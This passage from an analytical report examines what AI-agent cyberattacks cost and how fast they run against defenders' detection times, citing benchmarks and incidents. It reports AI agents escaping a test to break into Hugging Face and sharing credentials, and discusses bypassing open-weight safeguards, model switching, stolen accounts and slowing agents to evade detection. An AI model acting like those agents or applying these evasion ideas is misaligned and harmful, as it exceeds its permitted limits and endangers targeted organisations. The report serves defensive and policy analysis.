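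A price index that leaves out cached tokens can therefore miss large changes in the cost of an attack. For example, Anthropic cut its price for cached tokens to a quarter of what it had been. At Fable 5.2's other prices, that cut alone would have made such a run about 44% cheaper, but the standard weighting would have shown no change. Gundlach and colleagues included cached tokens for the software repairs, where an agent works through many steps, but they had no record of past cache prices, so they used current ones throughout.

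Those repairs are the only long, multi-step work in the three benchmarks, which makes them the most like an intrusion, but they also have the least data. The confidence interval for the annual change in price runs from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues say the results are consistent with no progress.

Small errors also matter more in long tasks. Suppose a large model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a distilled copy at a fifth of the price gets it right 98% of the time. They perform almost equally on a one-step question, but over 100 steps in which any error is fatal, the large model succeeds 37% of the time and the copy 13%. The copy's expected cost per success is therefore only about 45% lower, even though each attempt is 80% cheaper. Agents can recover from many errors, so the real penalty should be smaller. But Denain also notes that heavily distilled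 models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which suggests that falling benchmark prices overstate the savings on long attacks.

In the direct evidence from hacking, the cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell at a rate of more than 10-fold a year, but that comes from only one pair of models. For an attack that agents can already complete reliably, a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year is a reasonable working assumption. That range is a guess based on other kinds of work, and a rate of 3-fold or 30-fold a year wouldn't be very surprising.

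### What could slow or reverse the fall

According to 李, demand for high-end processors and the fast memory they use exceeds supply, and the shortage may last until 2028. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds that token prices fell this year while the cost of renting AI chips rose. That can continue as long as each chip produces more tokens. If an hour on a chip costs 20% more but yields three times as many tokens, the computing cost of each token falls by 60%.

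Better algorithms lower the price of a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 a year. At that rate, the price would halve every 7.6 months even if chips stopped delivering more computing per dollar and providers stopped cutting their margins. If a shortage also raised chip rents 30% a year, the price would halve about every ten months. Rents would have to triple every year to stop the decline. But better algorithms may become harder to find. Denain expects that below some size, models are too small to be capable general agents, no matter how well developers train them.

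Today's lowest prices may also be below the cost of serving the models. The investment research firm PitchBook argues in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) that they are, and that private lenders are paying the difference. Providers don't publish their costs in enough detail to check this. Subsidies can end abruptly. 叶 reports in *Token烧不动了？* that some users' monthly bills rose more than tenfold when the programming assistant GitHub Copilot began charging by the token in June 2026. Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.7 Flash is due to double on 1 January.

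Ending a subsidy would raise prices once, whereas slower improvement would delay every later halving. If a provider charges half of what a model costs to run, charging the full cost would double the price and set the decline back by one halving time, or about four to five months at Denain's rates. That delay would help defenders, but prices would then keep falling at the same rate as before.

Attackers can also avoid providers' price increases by running open-weight models themselves, although they still pay for hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. An attacker who already owns a suitable graphics card would pay for little more than electricity, regardless of chip rents, but a long attack could take much longer on one card than on a provider's servers.

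## What do attackers pay, and what is an attack worth to them?

Falling prices put a network at greater risk only when they lower the cost of an attack to what someone would pay for it. How much an attacker would pay depends on what they expect to gain, how often the attack works and how much money they have.

### The break-even point

For an attacker who wants to make money, a run is worth making if V, the average amount kept from a successful intrusion, is more than the expected cost per success. That cost is c/p, where c is the cost of a run and p is the chance that it succeeds. If a run costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, a success has to be worth more than $500.

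V can be far smaller than the ransom an attacker demands, because some victims refuse to pay and laundering the money costs money. If the attacker demands $20,000, a quarter of victims pay, and 60% of each payment is left after expenses, V is $3,000.

The attacker also needs enough money to get through a series of failures. Someone with only $200 can afford four of these $50 runs and will probably lose it all, even if the attack is profitable on average.

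### Why small targets become worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the economics of an attack for profit with a simple formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − (cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it).

The attacker pays the last term once, however many victims there are. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. This explains why criminals mostly attack popular software, even though it is better protected.

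Suppose an attacker can reach 1% of a program's users and make $20 from each. An exploit for the program with 10 million users brings in $2 million, so it is worth writing even if it takes $500,000 of experts' time. The program with 10,000 users brings in only $2,000. If its exploit costs $20,000, nobody motivated by money will write it. But if an agent can write it for $500, the attacker makes $1,500, and doing the same to 1,000 obscure programs makes as much as the one popular program did. (All these amounts are invented.)

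Language models can also increase the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware encrypts every victim's files and demands a similar ransom from each, because studying them individually takes too much labour. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could study victims instead, using half a million emails from 150 Enron employees. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, with just under 70% precision. A language model found over 600 with more than 95% precision, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee. A model also found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague. A conventional scanner would not have recognised this, and a criminal could use it for blackmail.

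When most runs fail, the failures can account for almost all of an attack's cost, as they did in Irregular's harder challenge. Carlini and colleagues thought unreliability would matter little, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value, but that reasoning applies to attacks that nearly always work.

They also expected models to threaten obscure software first, because in May 2025 models were still worse than experts at finding flaws. Models can now attack popular software too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on Firefox, which has about 200 million users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six successive versions for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

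The experiment also shows how much the fixed cost can matter. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic test environment. Firefox now ships an update every week, so an exploit may not work for long. An attacker who makes $1 from each victim would need 1,000 victims to recover the cost of one exploit and about 100,000 to recover that of the whole project.

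### A small firm and a large one

Suppose the attacker wants a ransom instead of the furniture wholesaler's customer list, and is also considering a manufacturer with 20,000 employees. The attacker would demand $20,000 from the wholesaler and $5 million from the manufacturer. With the same payment rate and expenses as before, V is $3,000 for the wholesaler and $750,000 for the manufacturer. Human experts cost $100 an hour, and an attempt takes them 20 hours for the wholesaler and 1,000 hours for the manufacturer. The ransoms, labour costs and success rates are all assumptions.

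| Target and attacker | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Expected profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler, human expert | $2,000 | 50% | −$500 |
| Wholesaler, agent | $50 | 10% | $250 |
| Manufacturer, human team | $100,000 | 25% | $87,500 |
| Manufacturer, agent | $2,000 | 1% | $5,500 |

The agent makes the wholesaler worth attacking for the first time. The manufacturer was already worth attacking, and the agent may not be the better choice there. If the manufacturer's security team noticed the attempts and shut the attacker out after ten runs, the agent would have less than a 10% chance of success and an expected profit of about $53,000, compared with $87,500 for the human team.

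Human attackers also have to consider what else they could do with their time. The team makes $87.50 after wages for each hour it spends on the manufacturer. To match that, a 20-hour attempt on the wholesaler would have to make a profit of $1,750, which requires V to be $7,500. A 50-person software company rarely faces expert intruders, however weak its defences, because the experts have more valuable targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this protection attacker scarcity.

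Agents mostly remove that protection because an attacker can run many copies at once. Attacking 1,000 firms like the wholesaler would cost $50,000 in tokens and bring in about $300,000. Human experts would need 20,000 hours to do the same, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

Small firms were never entirely safe. Whitehouse (*CTO at NCSC Summary*, 2026) quotes a City of London Police assessment in which small and medium-sized firms made 175 reports in 2025–26, 54% of the total. The police think small security budgets attract attackers. But most firms are small, so that share isn't much evidence that criminals prefer them.

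The risk of arrest may also cost the attacker more than the tokens do. If an attacker would pay $250,000 to avoid arrest, and each run carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of it, the risk would cost $250 per run. That is five times the price of the tokens, and it would wipe out the agent's profit from the wholesaler. For attacks this cheap, better policing could deter more criminals than more expensive computing would.

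### Agents compared with human experts

A human expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. Rodriguez and colleagues used $500,000 a year for a Google security expert, or about $250 an hour, which would raise the cost to $5,000. If the expert always succeeds, an agent that costs $85 a run is cheaper per success when it finishes more than about 4% of its runs at the lower wage, or 2% at the higher one.

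The best agents are well above those rates. GPT-5.5 finished three runs in ten, so it would be cheaper than the $2,000 expert if a run cost less than $600. A typical attack on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which would buy less than two hours of the same expert's time.

Finding new flaws costs more, but it replaces work that fewer people can do. The security blogger lucavauda collects several costs for Claude Mythos Preview in *Failure got cheap*. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that human reviewers had missed. The search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000 in total, which is about two weeks' pay for an expert at $250 an hour. The model also built a working attack on a known Linux flaw in about a day for under $2,000.

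Buyers offer far more for the best exploits. According to lucavauda, the exploit broker Crowdfense pays up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone and up to $3 million for one on the Chrome browser. These offers show that some buyers would pay a very large token bill for the right result. The gap between $2,000 and $7 million doesn't show how much cheaper agents are than people, because Crowdfense's figures are maximum prices for attacks on some of the best-protected products in the world.

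According to lucavauda, low costs mainly increase the number of attempts, since an attacker who pays $20 per run can afford to fail hundreds of times. The attempts can also build on each other. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they left each other messages containing credentials and techniques. Most of the 17,600 recorded actions achieved nothing, and an attacker using a human team would have had to pay wages for that work.

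### Which attackers would a bill deter?

The effect of a given bill depends on the attacker who pays it. The table compares four kinds of attacker. The values of V for the two criminals come from the worked examples, and the values for the other two are guesses.

| Attacker | Most they would pay for a success | Bill of $100 | Bill of $10,000 | Bill of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $50 | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred |
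| Criminal who attacks small firms | $3,000 | Attacks | Deterred | Deterred |
| Gang that attacks large firms | $750,000 | Attacks | Attacks | Deterred |
| Government-backed group | Several million dollars | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |

A bill of $10,000 therefore protects the wholesaler from nearly everyone who would attack it for money, but it does little to protect the manufacturer. Some gangs would still struggle to pay. If $10,000 is the expected cost per success and each run has a small chance of working, a gang needs about $23,000 for a 90% chance of success, and a new gang may not have that much.

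Even $1 million is a small sum to the richest attackers. According to a post by lucavauda, North Korea's hackers stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 2,000 times as much. lucavauda also cites an estimate that designing Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, cost around $100 million. Carlini and colleagues leave governments out of their analysis because governments already have all the resources they need.

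Making attacks unprofitable also does not protect networks from attackers who want to cause damage and do not expect to earn anything. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines programs like NotPetya that spread by themselves and destroy data, and it treats attackers' willingness separately from their capability. In its small pilot survey, the median estimate by experts and forecasters of annual damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that the necessary exploits were widely available.

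Most successful attacks whose cost has been measured now cost closer to $100 than to $10,000. Chrome is the clearest exception. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on it without finding a working attack. By the rule of thumb for unsuccessful runs, a success would probably cost at least $33,000. That would deter the criminal who attacks small firms but not the gang, especially since the gang could reuse the exploit.

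### Cheaper models that anyone can download

An attacker can often spend less by using an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with the closed models that performed most like them on short hacking tasks.

| Models compared | 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Average task that both solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
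| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

These are the developers' own list prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 for the same number of tokens but only 45 times cheaper per task. If the mix of token types was similar, DeepSeek used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5 to do the same work. GLM-5.2 probably used about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. Both cheaper models save money on tasks they can do reliably.

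On The Last Ones, though, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier when it came out. Short tasks each test one skill, so a model can do well on average despite a serious weakness that can block every later step in a long attack. As with GLM-5.2, the cause may instead have been poor planning.

In one set of exploit tests, the most serious outcome was a model running its own code on the target. The US standards agency NIST reports that another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, failed to do this in all 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. But lucavauda cites results in which K3 finished The Last Ones in one run out of ten, so a gap in one skill doesn't always stop a whole attack.

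A very low price can make up for a very low success rate. If a model that costs $85 per run finished an attack 30% of the time, a model that costs $1.19 per run would need to finish only about 0.4% of the time to match its expected cost per success. AISI's ten runs per model could easily miss a success rate that low. A thousand runs would cost a determined criminal $1,190. But more runs won't help if the model lacks a necessary skill and stops at the same step every time.

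An attacker could also save money by switching models partway through. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, so an attacker could use the cheaper model until then and give the credentials it stole to a better one. Tests that use a single model from start to finish don't measure this saving.

Open-weight models appear to trail closed models by more on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI's estimate that they are 4 to 7 months behind combines both comparisons. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on The Last Ones, a long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

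Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged only four months since January, which suggests that hacking is one of the harder skills for open-weight developers to match.

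The models have kept improving, though the lag has not clearly shrunk. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

### Paying less than the list price

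In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* explains how organisations can defend against "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects a model to hacking tools and manages its work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software use a provider's model.

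Illegal resellers sell access to a model without the provider's permission. They may charge attackers far less than the list price, particularly if they use stolen accounts and pay the provider nothing. An attacker who steals an account pays nothing for tokens, because the bill goes to the account's owner. In either case the computing costs the same, but someone else pays for it, so C falls for the attacker.

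This supply is less dependable than ordinary access. An owner who notices an unexpected bill can cancel the account, and a provider can close it in the middle of an attack. Long intrusions are more likely to lose access this way because they use more tokens over more hours. The NCSC's warning doesn't include resellers' prices, so it doesn't show how large the discount usually is.

Frameworks spare attackers much of the work of building and testing their own software, though they don't make tokens cheaper. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), a developer published the ARTEX framework for free in July, and people had copied it more than 12,000 times before the developer closed the source code in October.

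The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested ARTEX in November with a version of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safety restrictions. ARTEX took over a server running an outdated version of GitLab, a program for storing source code, in about 35 minutes for roughly €2. It also defaced a website deliberately filled with flaws for training, in about a minute and for less than €0.20.

These figures are for taking over single, weak targets. The €2 covers only the model, and the 35 minutes exclude the time ARTEX needed to identify the server's GitLab version, which it had trouble doing. Breaking into a whole company would take more time and money. Even so, €2 is too little to deter attackers, and the test used a model that anyone can download and a framework that thousands of people have.

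Who uses the frameworks matters as much as their low cost. Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-backed groups use ARTEX. The British NCSC says the tools are noisy, exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new abilities. A group that could already break in by hand therefore gains mainly cheaper and faster work. Someone with little skill gains more, because a ready-made framework replaces expertise they would otherwise have to buy.

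### Access as a separate barrier

Some attackers could easily pay for the best model but can't get access to it. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Defenders got this head start regardless of what attackers could pay, because the restriction excluded a gang with $1 million as well as a hobbyist with $50.

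An attacker's C is the lowest expected cost among the models the attacker can use, so blocking one model raises C only to the cost of using the next cheapest. Suppose an intrusion costs $168 with a restricted model and $2,000 with one that anyone can download. The restriction stops a criminal who would pay $1,000, but not one who would pay $3,000. If no unrestricted model can complete the attack, the restriction stops both criminals, even if tokens are free.

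Safeguards are a much weaker barrier in models that anyone can download. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on the protected Claude models they tested. If each try works 64% of the time, an attacker needs fewer than two tries on average. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, but other testers report similar problems with open-weight models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, AISI tried again.

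Refusals are a bigger obstacle when a provider controls the model, because the provider may close an account after repeated attempts. Using a stolen account passes the bill to someone else, but the model's safeguards still apply unless the account's owner had permission for security work. Accounts with that permission are therefore especially valuable to steal.

Restrictions on access can also change much more abruptly than prices. On 12 June 2026, according to lucavauda, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way once its developer has published the weights, so only cost and whatever skill the attacker still needs limit the attacks it can carry out.

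The same restrictions can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, Claude's safeguards blocked its requests to analyse the attack, because taking an exploit apart looks much like preparing one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, decoded the stolen data, and found about four times as many exposed secrets as in its first search.

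## How many hours do defenders have?

An attacker who can afford an intrusion still needs time to carry it out, and defenders can use that time to find the foothold and cut it off. The best agents can now complete a whole attack on a simulated network in less than a day, while many organisations take days or weeks to notice an intruder.

### Why a cheaper attack isn't always a faster one

The time that one attack takes is roughly

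T = L/v + W,

where L is the number of tokens the model writes on the longest sequence of dependent steps, v is the speed at which it writes them, and W is the time spent waiting for tools along that sequence. One step depends on another if it can't start until the other has finished. At the wholesaler, for example, the agent can't log in to the database server until it has found a password. The cost of an attack, by contrast, includes every token that every agent reads or writes.

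A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With the token mix assumed earlier, the model would have written about 1.7 million tokens. At 60 tokens per second (an invented speed), writing would take 7.9 hours, leaving 7.5 hours for running commands, rereading the history and waiting for AISI's safety monitor. The table shows how various changes would affect the run.

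| Change | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| Tokens at half the price | $84 | 15.4 hours |
| Half as many tokens, same waiting | $84 | 11.5 hours |
| Half as many tokens and half the waiting | $84 | 7.7 hours |
| Double the price for 2.5 times the writing speed | $336 | 10.7 hours |
| Twelve agents racing, all stopped when one finishes | About $700 | 5.3 hours |

Halving the price per token saves as much money as halving the number of tokens, but only using fewer tokens saves time. Faster service speeds up the model but not the commands it runs, so on Anthropic's terms for Fable 5.2, an attacker would pay twice as much to finish only about 30% sooner.

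Discounts for slow service aren't worth the delay for an intruder. OpenAI's 40% discount on background requests would save $67 on this run, but each call has to wait for the one before it, so the delays add up. If an attack needed 1,500 calls in sequence and each waited ten minutes, it would take an extra 250 hours, or more than ten days.

The last row of the table is based on how much the run times varied. The fastest of AISI's twelve runs took about a third of the median time. An attacker who started twelve agents at once could expect the first to finish in about that time. Running all twelve until then would cost roughly $700, at about $11 per agent per hour, which is trivial for a gang that expects to make $750,000. But AISI's runs were separate attempts, and twelve agents on one real network might get in each other's way and would probably set off more alarms.

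Agents can also divide the work. If a share s of a 15-hour attack has to happen in sequence, N agents need 15 × (s + (1 − s)/N) hours. With half the work in sequence, ten agents would take 8.25 hours, a hundred would take about 7.6, and no number of agents could take less than 7.5.

Attacking many victims in parallel can slow the defenders' response, though it doesn't shorten any single attack. A company that monitors 500 small firms might face dozens of intrusions in one night, and some of its customers would have to wait for help.

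### How quickly attackers move and defenders notice

Breakout time is the period between an attacker's first access and their move to a second machine. It averaged 29 minutes for criminals in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the *2026 Global Threat Report* from CrowdStrike, a security company. CrowdStrike says the average attacker was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The 2025 average covers only criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike observed and in which the attacker reached a second machine. It is weak evidence about autonomous agents because attackers in 2025 mostly used AI to speed up their existing methods.

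Breakout time is how long defenders have while the problem is confined to one machine, so an attack with a short breakout time can still be long overall. If the wholesaler disconnects the clerk's laptop within half an hour, that may end the attack. If it waits longer, it would also have to find every other machine and password the attacker controls.

Some attackers can steal data without moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers the year to June 2026, describes a criminal group that phones employees and tricks them into giving it access to their accounts. The group then takes data from the company's online applications. It has gone from account takeover to theft in under five minutes.

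Dwell time is the time from an attacker's entry to detection. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, puts the global median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant calculates this from its own investigations of targeted attacks. Espionage cases had a median of 122 days, as did cases of North Koreans who used false identities to get IT jobs.

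Attackers went undetected for a median of about nine days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Early discovery can therefore mean that the attacker finished quickly and demanded money, rather than that the defenders were alert.

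Mandiant's sample could be biased in either direction. Companies that catch an intruder within an hour may never call Mandiant, which would make the median too long. Companies that never notice an intruder don't call either, which would make the median too short.

Mandiant also reports a median of 22 seconds between one group gaining access and a second group receiving it, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This hand-off occurred in only 9% of investigations, and the first group often makes it by installing the second group's software during the initial infection. In one case, about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand. Defenders may therefore have more than 22 seconds, but they can't assume that a minor infection will stay minor.

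The most widely quoted figure for containment comes from IBM's annual survey. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The survey covers 602 organisations that had a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Mandiant reports medians, but these are averages, which a few very long cases can raise. Containing a breach can also involve many systems, so the 64-day average doesn't show how long a company needs to disconnect one laptop. No figure here measures the hours between an alarm and the attacker losing access, which a defender facing an agent most needs to know.

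### A 15-hour attack against three teams

A team that takes D hours to detect an attack and K more to cut the attacker off succeeds only if D + K is less than T. The table shows T − D, the time left to cut the attacker off after detection. The first row uses GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, and the third uses GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest.

| Length of attack | Detected after one hour | Detected after one day | Detected after two weeks |
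|---|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours | 41.6 hours left | 18.6 hours left | 12 days too late |
| 15 hours | 14 hours left | 9 hours too late | 13 days too late |
| 5.3 hours | 4.3 hours left | 19 hours too late | 14 days too late |

In a 15-hour attack, the fastest team has most of a day to respond, while the other two can only clean up afterwards. Speeding up the attack further would hurt only the fastest team, because the other two are already too slow. The fall from 42.6 hours to about 15 mattered most to a team that takes a day, which could have responded in time before but no longer can. An organisation that takes two weeks would be too slow to stop any of the three attacks, so faster agents make little difference to its chances of preventing the theft.

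Detecting an attack within an hour helps only if a person or software then responds. If an agent starts attacking the wholesaler at 6 p.m. on Friday and sets off an alarm at 7 p.m. that goes unanswered, it finishes at 9 a.m. on Saturday. The staff come back at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours after the attack began. Human intruders also work at weekends, but an agent can continue through the night without anyone taking over.

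Detection times also vary widely around the median, so even a slow organisation will catch some attacks early. If the chance of detection were the same in every hour, an organisation with a median of 14 days would notice about 3% of intrusions within 15 hours, and one with a median of one day would notice 35%. The 3% is probably too low for current AI agents, because Mandiant's median includes many intruders who were trying hard to hide.

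### Real intrusions by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company's threat intelligence team found and disrupted. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing data for theft.

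The remaining human work limits how fast such a campaign can go. If people did 10% to 20% of the work, and this took 10% to 20% of the time, instantly automating everything else would make the campaign only five to ten times as fast. Anthropic could notice the campaign because the attackers were using its model rather than an open-weight one on their own computers.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, dividing it into nine phases between 9 and 13 July 2026. The agents gained a foothold and a channel for controlling it on the first day, and their activity spiked on the third. They averaged about 150 to 190 actions an hour over the whole period. Despite the agents' speed, a team that noticed the break-in within a day would have had several more days to limit the damage.

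An attack described by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, was much quicker. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents helped an attacker break into a company's network in under ten hours. *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agents carried out every step, using more than 50 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue and exploiting only known weaknesses. Unit 42 estimated that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. That is about 34 times as long in elapsed time, but only about eight times as long if two weeks means 80 hours of one person's work.

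Cornelißen also points out that Unit 42 first called the incident a ransomware attack and later corrected its account. It was an intrusion followed by extortion. Employees notice ransomware because it encrypts files and stops systems from working, but an attacker who only copies data and demands money doesn't give defenders that warning.

The shortest published attack time comes from David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency who was helping an unnamed company respond to a breach. *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (Bureau of AI, 2026) summarises his account on CNN, in which more than 30 types of agents stole data and encrypted the company's entire file system within 14 minutes. The agents had valid credentials and exploited a flaw in the application's two-factor login. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems began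 to fail. This is one responder's account of an incident still in progress, but if it is right, even a team that took an hour to detect the attack would have been too late.

The October 2026 attack on the European Commission shows how slowly a defender can learn what has happened. The Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 26 October after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). On 19 November, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had contained many elements of the campaign but declined to say whether the attack was over. The spokesperson did not say when the attackers got in, so these dates don't show how long they were inside before the Commission detected them.

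*European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a POLITICO report that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of that disruption. A defender who waits four days for confirmation could easily be too late, since that is more than six times as long as a 15-hour attack. But acting on the first sign of an attack will sometimes mean shutting down payroll because of a false alarm.

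Martin also reports an FBI warning that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access gives an attacker wide control of a system, but the attacker may still have to find and copy the data. The FBI's interval therefore starts before response time does and may also end before it does.

These cases show that attacks by agents can take anything from minutes to days. All the published attack times are shorter than Mandiant's median dwell time of two weeks. The cases aren't enough to estimate how long a typical attack by agents takes, because victims and investigators usually publish the incidents they notice and find remarkable, and the FBI's three hours applies only to "some intrusions".

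### Noisy attacks

Martin reports from the NCSC's November advice that the software running current agents is noisy and therefore easy to detect, which is a serious weakness in an intruder. The software searches exhaustively, whereas a skilled person might try only the few approaches most likely to work. Each failed login or unusual request can leave a record or set off an alarm. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the incidents the NCSC saw involved automated attempts to exploit an organisation's internet-facing systems "in quick succession".

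This noise could greatly shorten D. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alarm that a defender takes seriously. An agent that takes 1,500 actions has a 78% chance of setting off at least one. If a better model needs only 750 actions, the chance falls to 53%. A model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore make an attack harder to detect as well as cheaper and faster.

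The NCSC warns that these attacks may become less noisy if future frameworks "prioritise stealth". An agent could work more slowly to blend in with normal activity. At one action every five minutes, 1,500 actions would take 125 hours, or just over five days, without necessarily using more tokens. Slowing down would give defenders more time to notice the attack, so it would help the attacker only if it cut the hourly chance of detection by a larger factor than it lengthened the attack. Human spies evidently find it worthwhile to move slowly, since half of Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for more than 122 days.

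GPT-6 Astra barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's evasion tests, which is some evidence that stealth isn't improving as quickly as other hacking skills. But an agent might avoid detection far more often if its developers trained it or designed its framework for that purpose.

Attackers can also combine a noisy agent with a careful person. According to Faisal, some of the attacks that the NCSC saw left a foothold in the network for agents or humans to use later. If nobody acts on the first alarms, a person could return weeks later and move quietly, and the evidence of how they got in may be gone by then. Mandiant says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, while intrusions using one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, went undetected for an average of 393 days.

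A noisy attack is easy to detect only if it stands out from other activity. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day from their customers' systems and send about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate of people. CrowdStrike doesn't present all of this activity as hostile, and some presumably comes from agents employees use for ordinary work. As more companies use such agents, rapid automated activity will become a less reliable sign of an attack.

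The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a structural advantage. In its annual report, described in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency argues that defenders own or operate the environment, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. At the wholesaler, nobody in accounts needs to connect to the database server at three in the morning, so an alert for that would catch an intruder and raise few false alarms. But the NCSC says this advantage requires investment. Its chief technology officer for architecture has also warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

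### What an undefended range can measure

Ranges without a security team measure T but not D or K. They measure T fairly well when the agent starts with a foothold, as it effectively did in Zero Energy, because the clock then covers the same period as response time. Unit 42's case took less than ten hours on a real company's network, between GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and median times. This is only a rough check, since the two networks may have differed a lot, but it suggests range times aren't wildly unrealistic.

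A real attack could still take much longer than a run on a range. Defenders might remove the agent halfway through and force it to start again, or the agent might have to work slowly to avoid detection. A real attack could also be much shorter, as in the five-minute thefts that CrowdStrike describes, which skipped most of the stages that a range includes.

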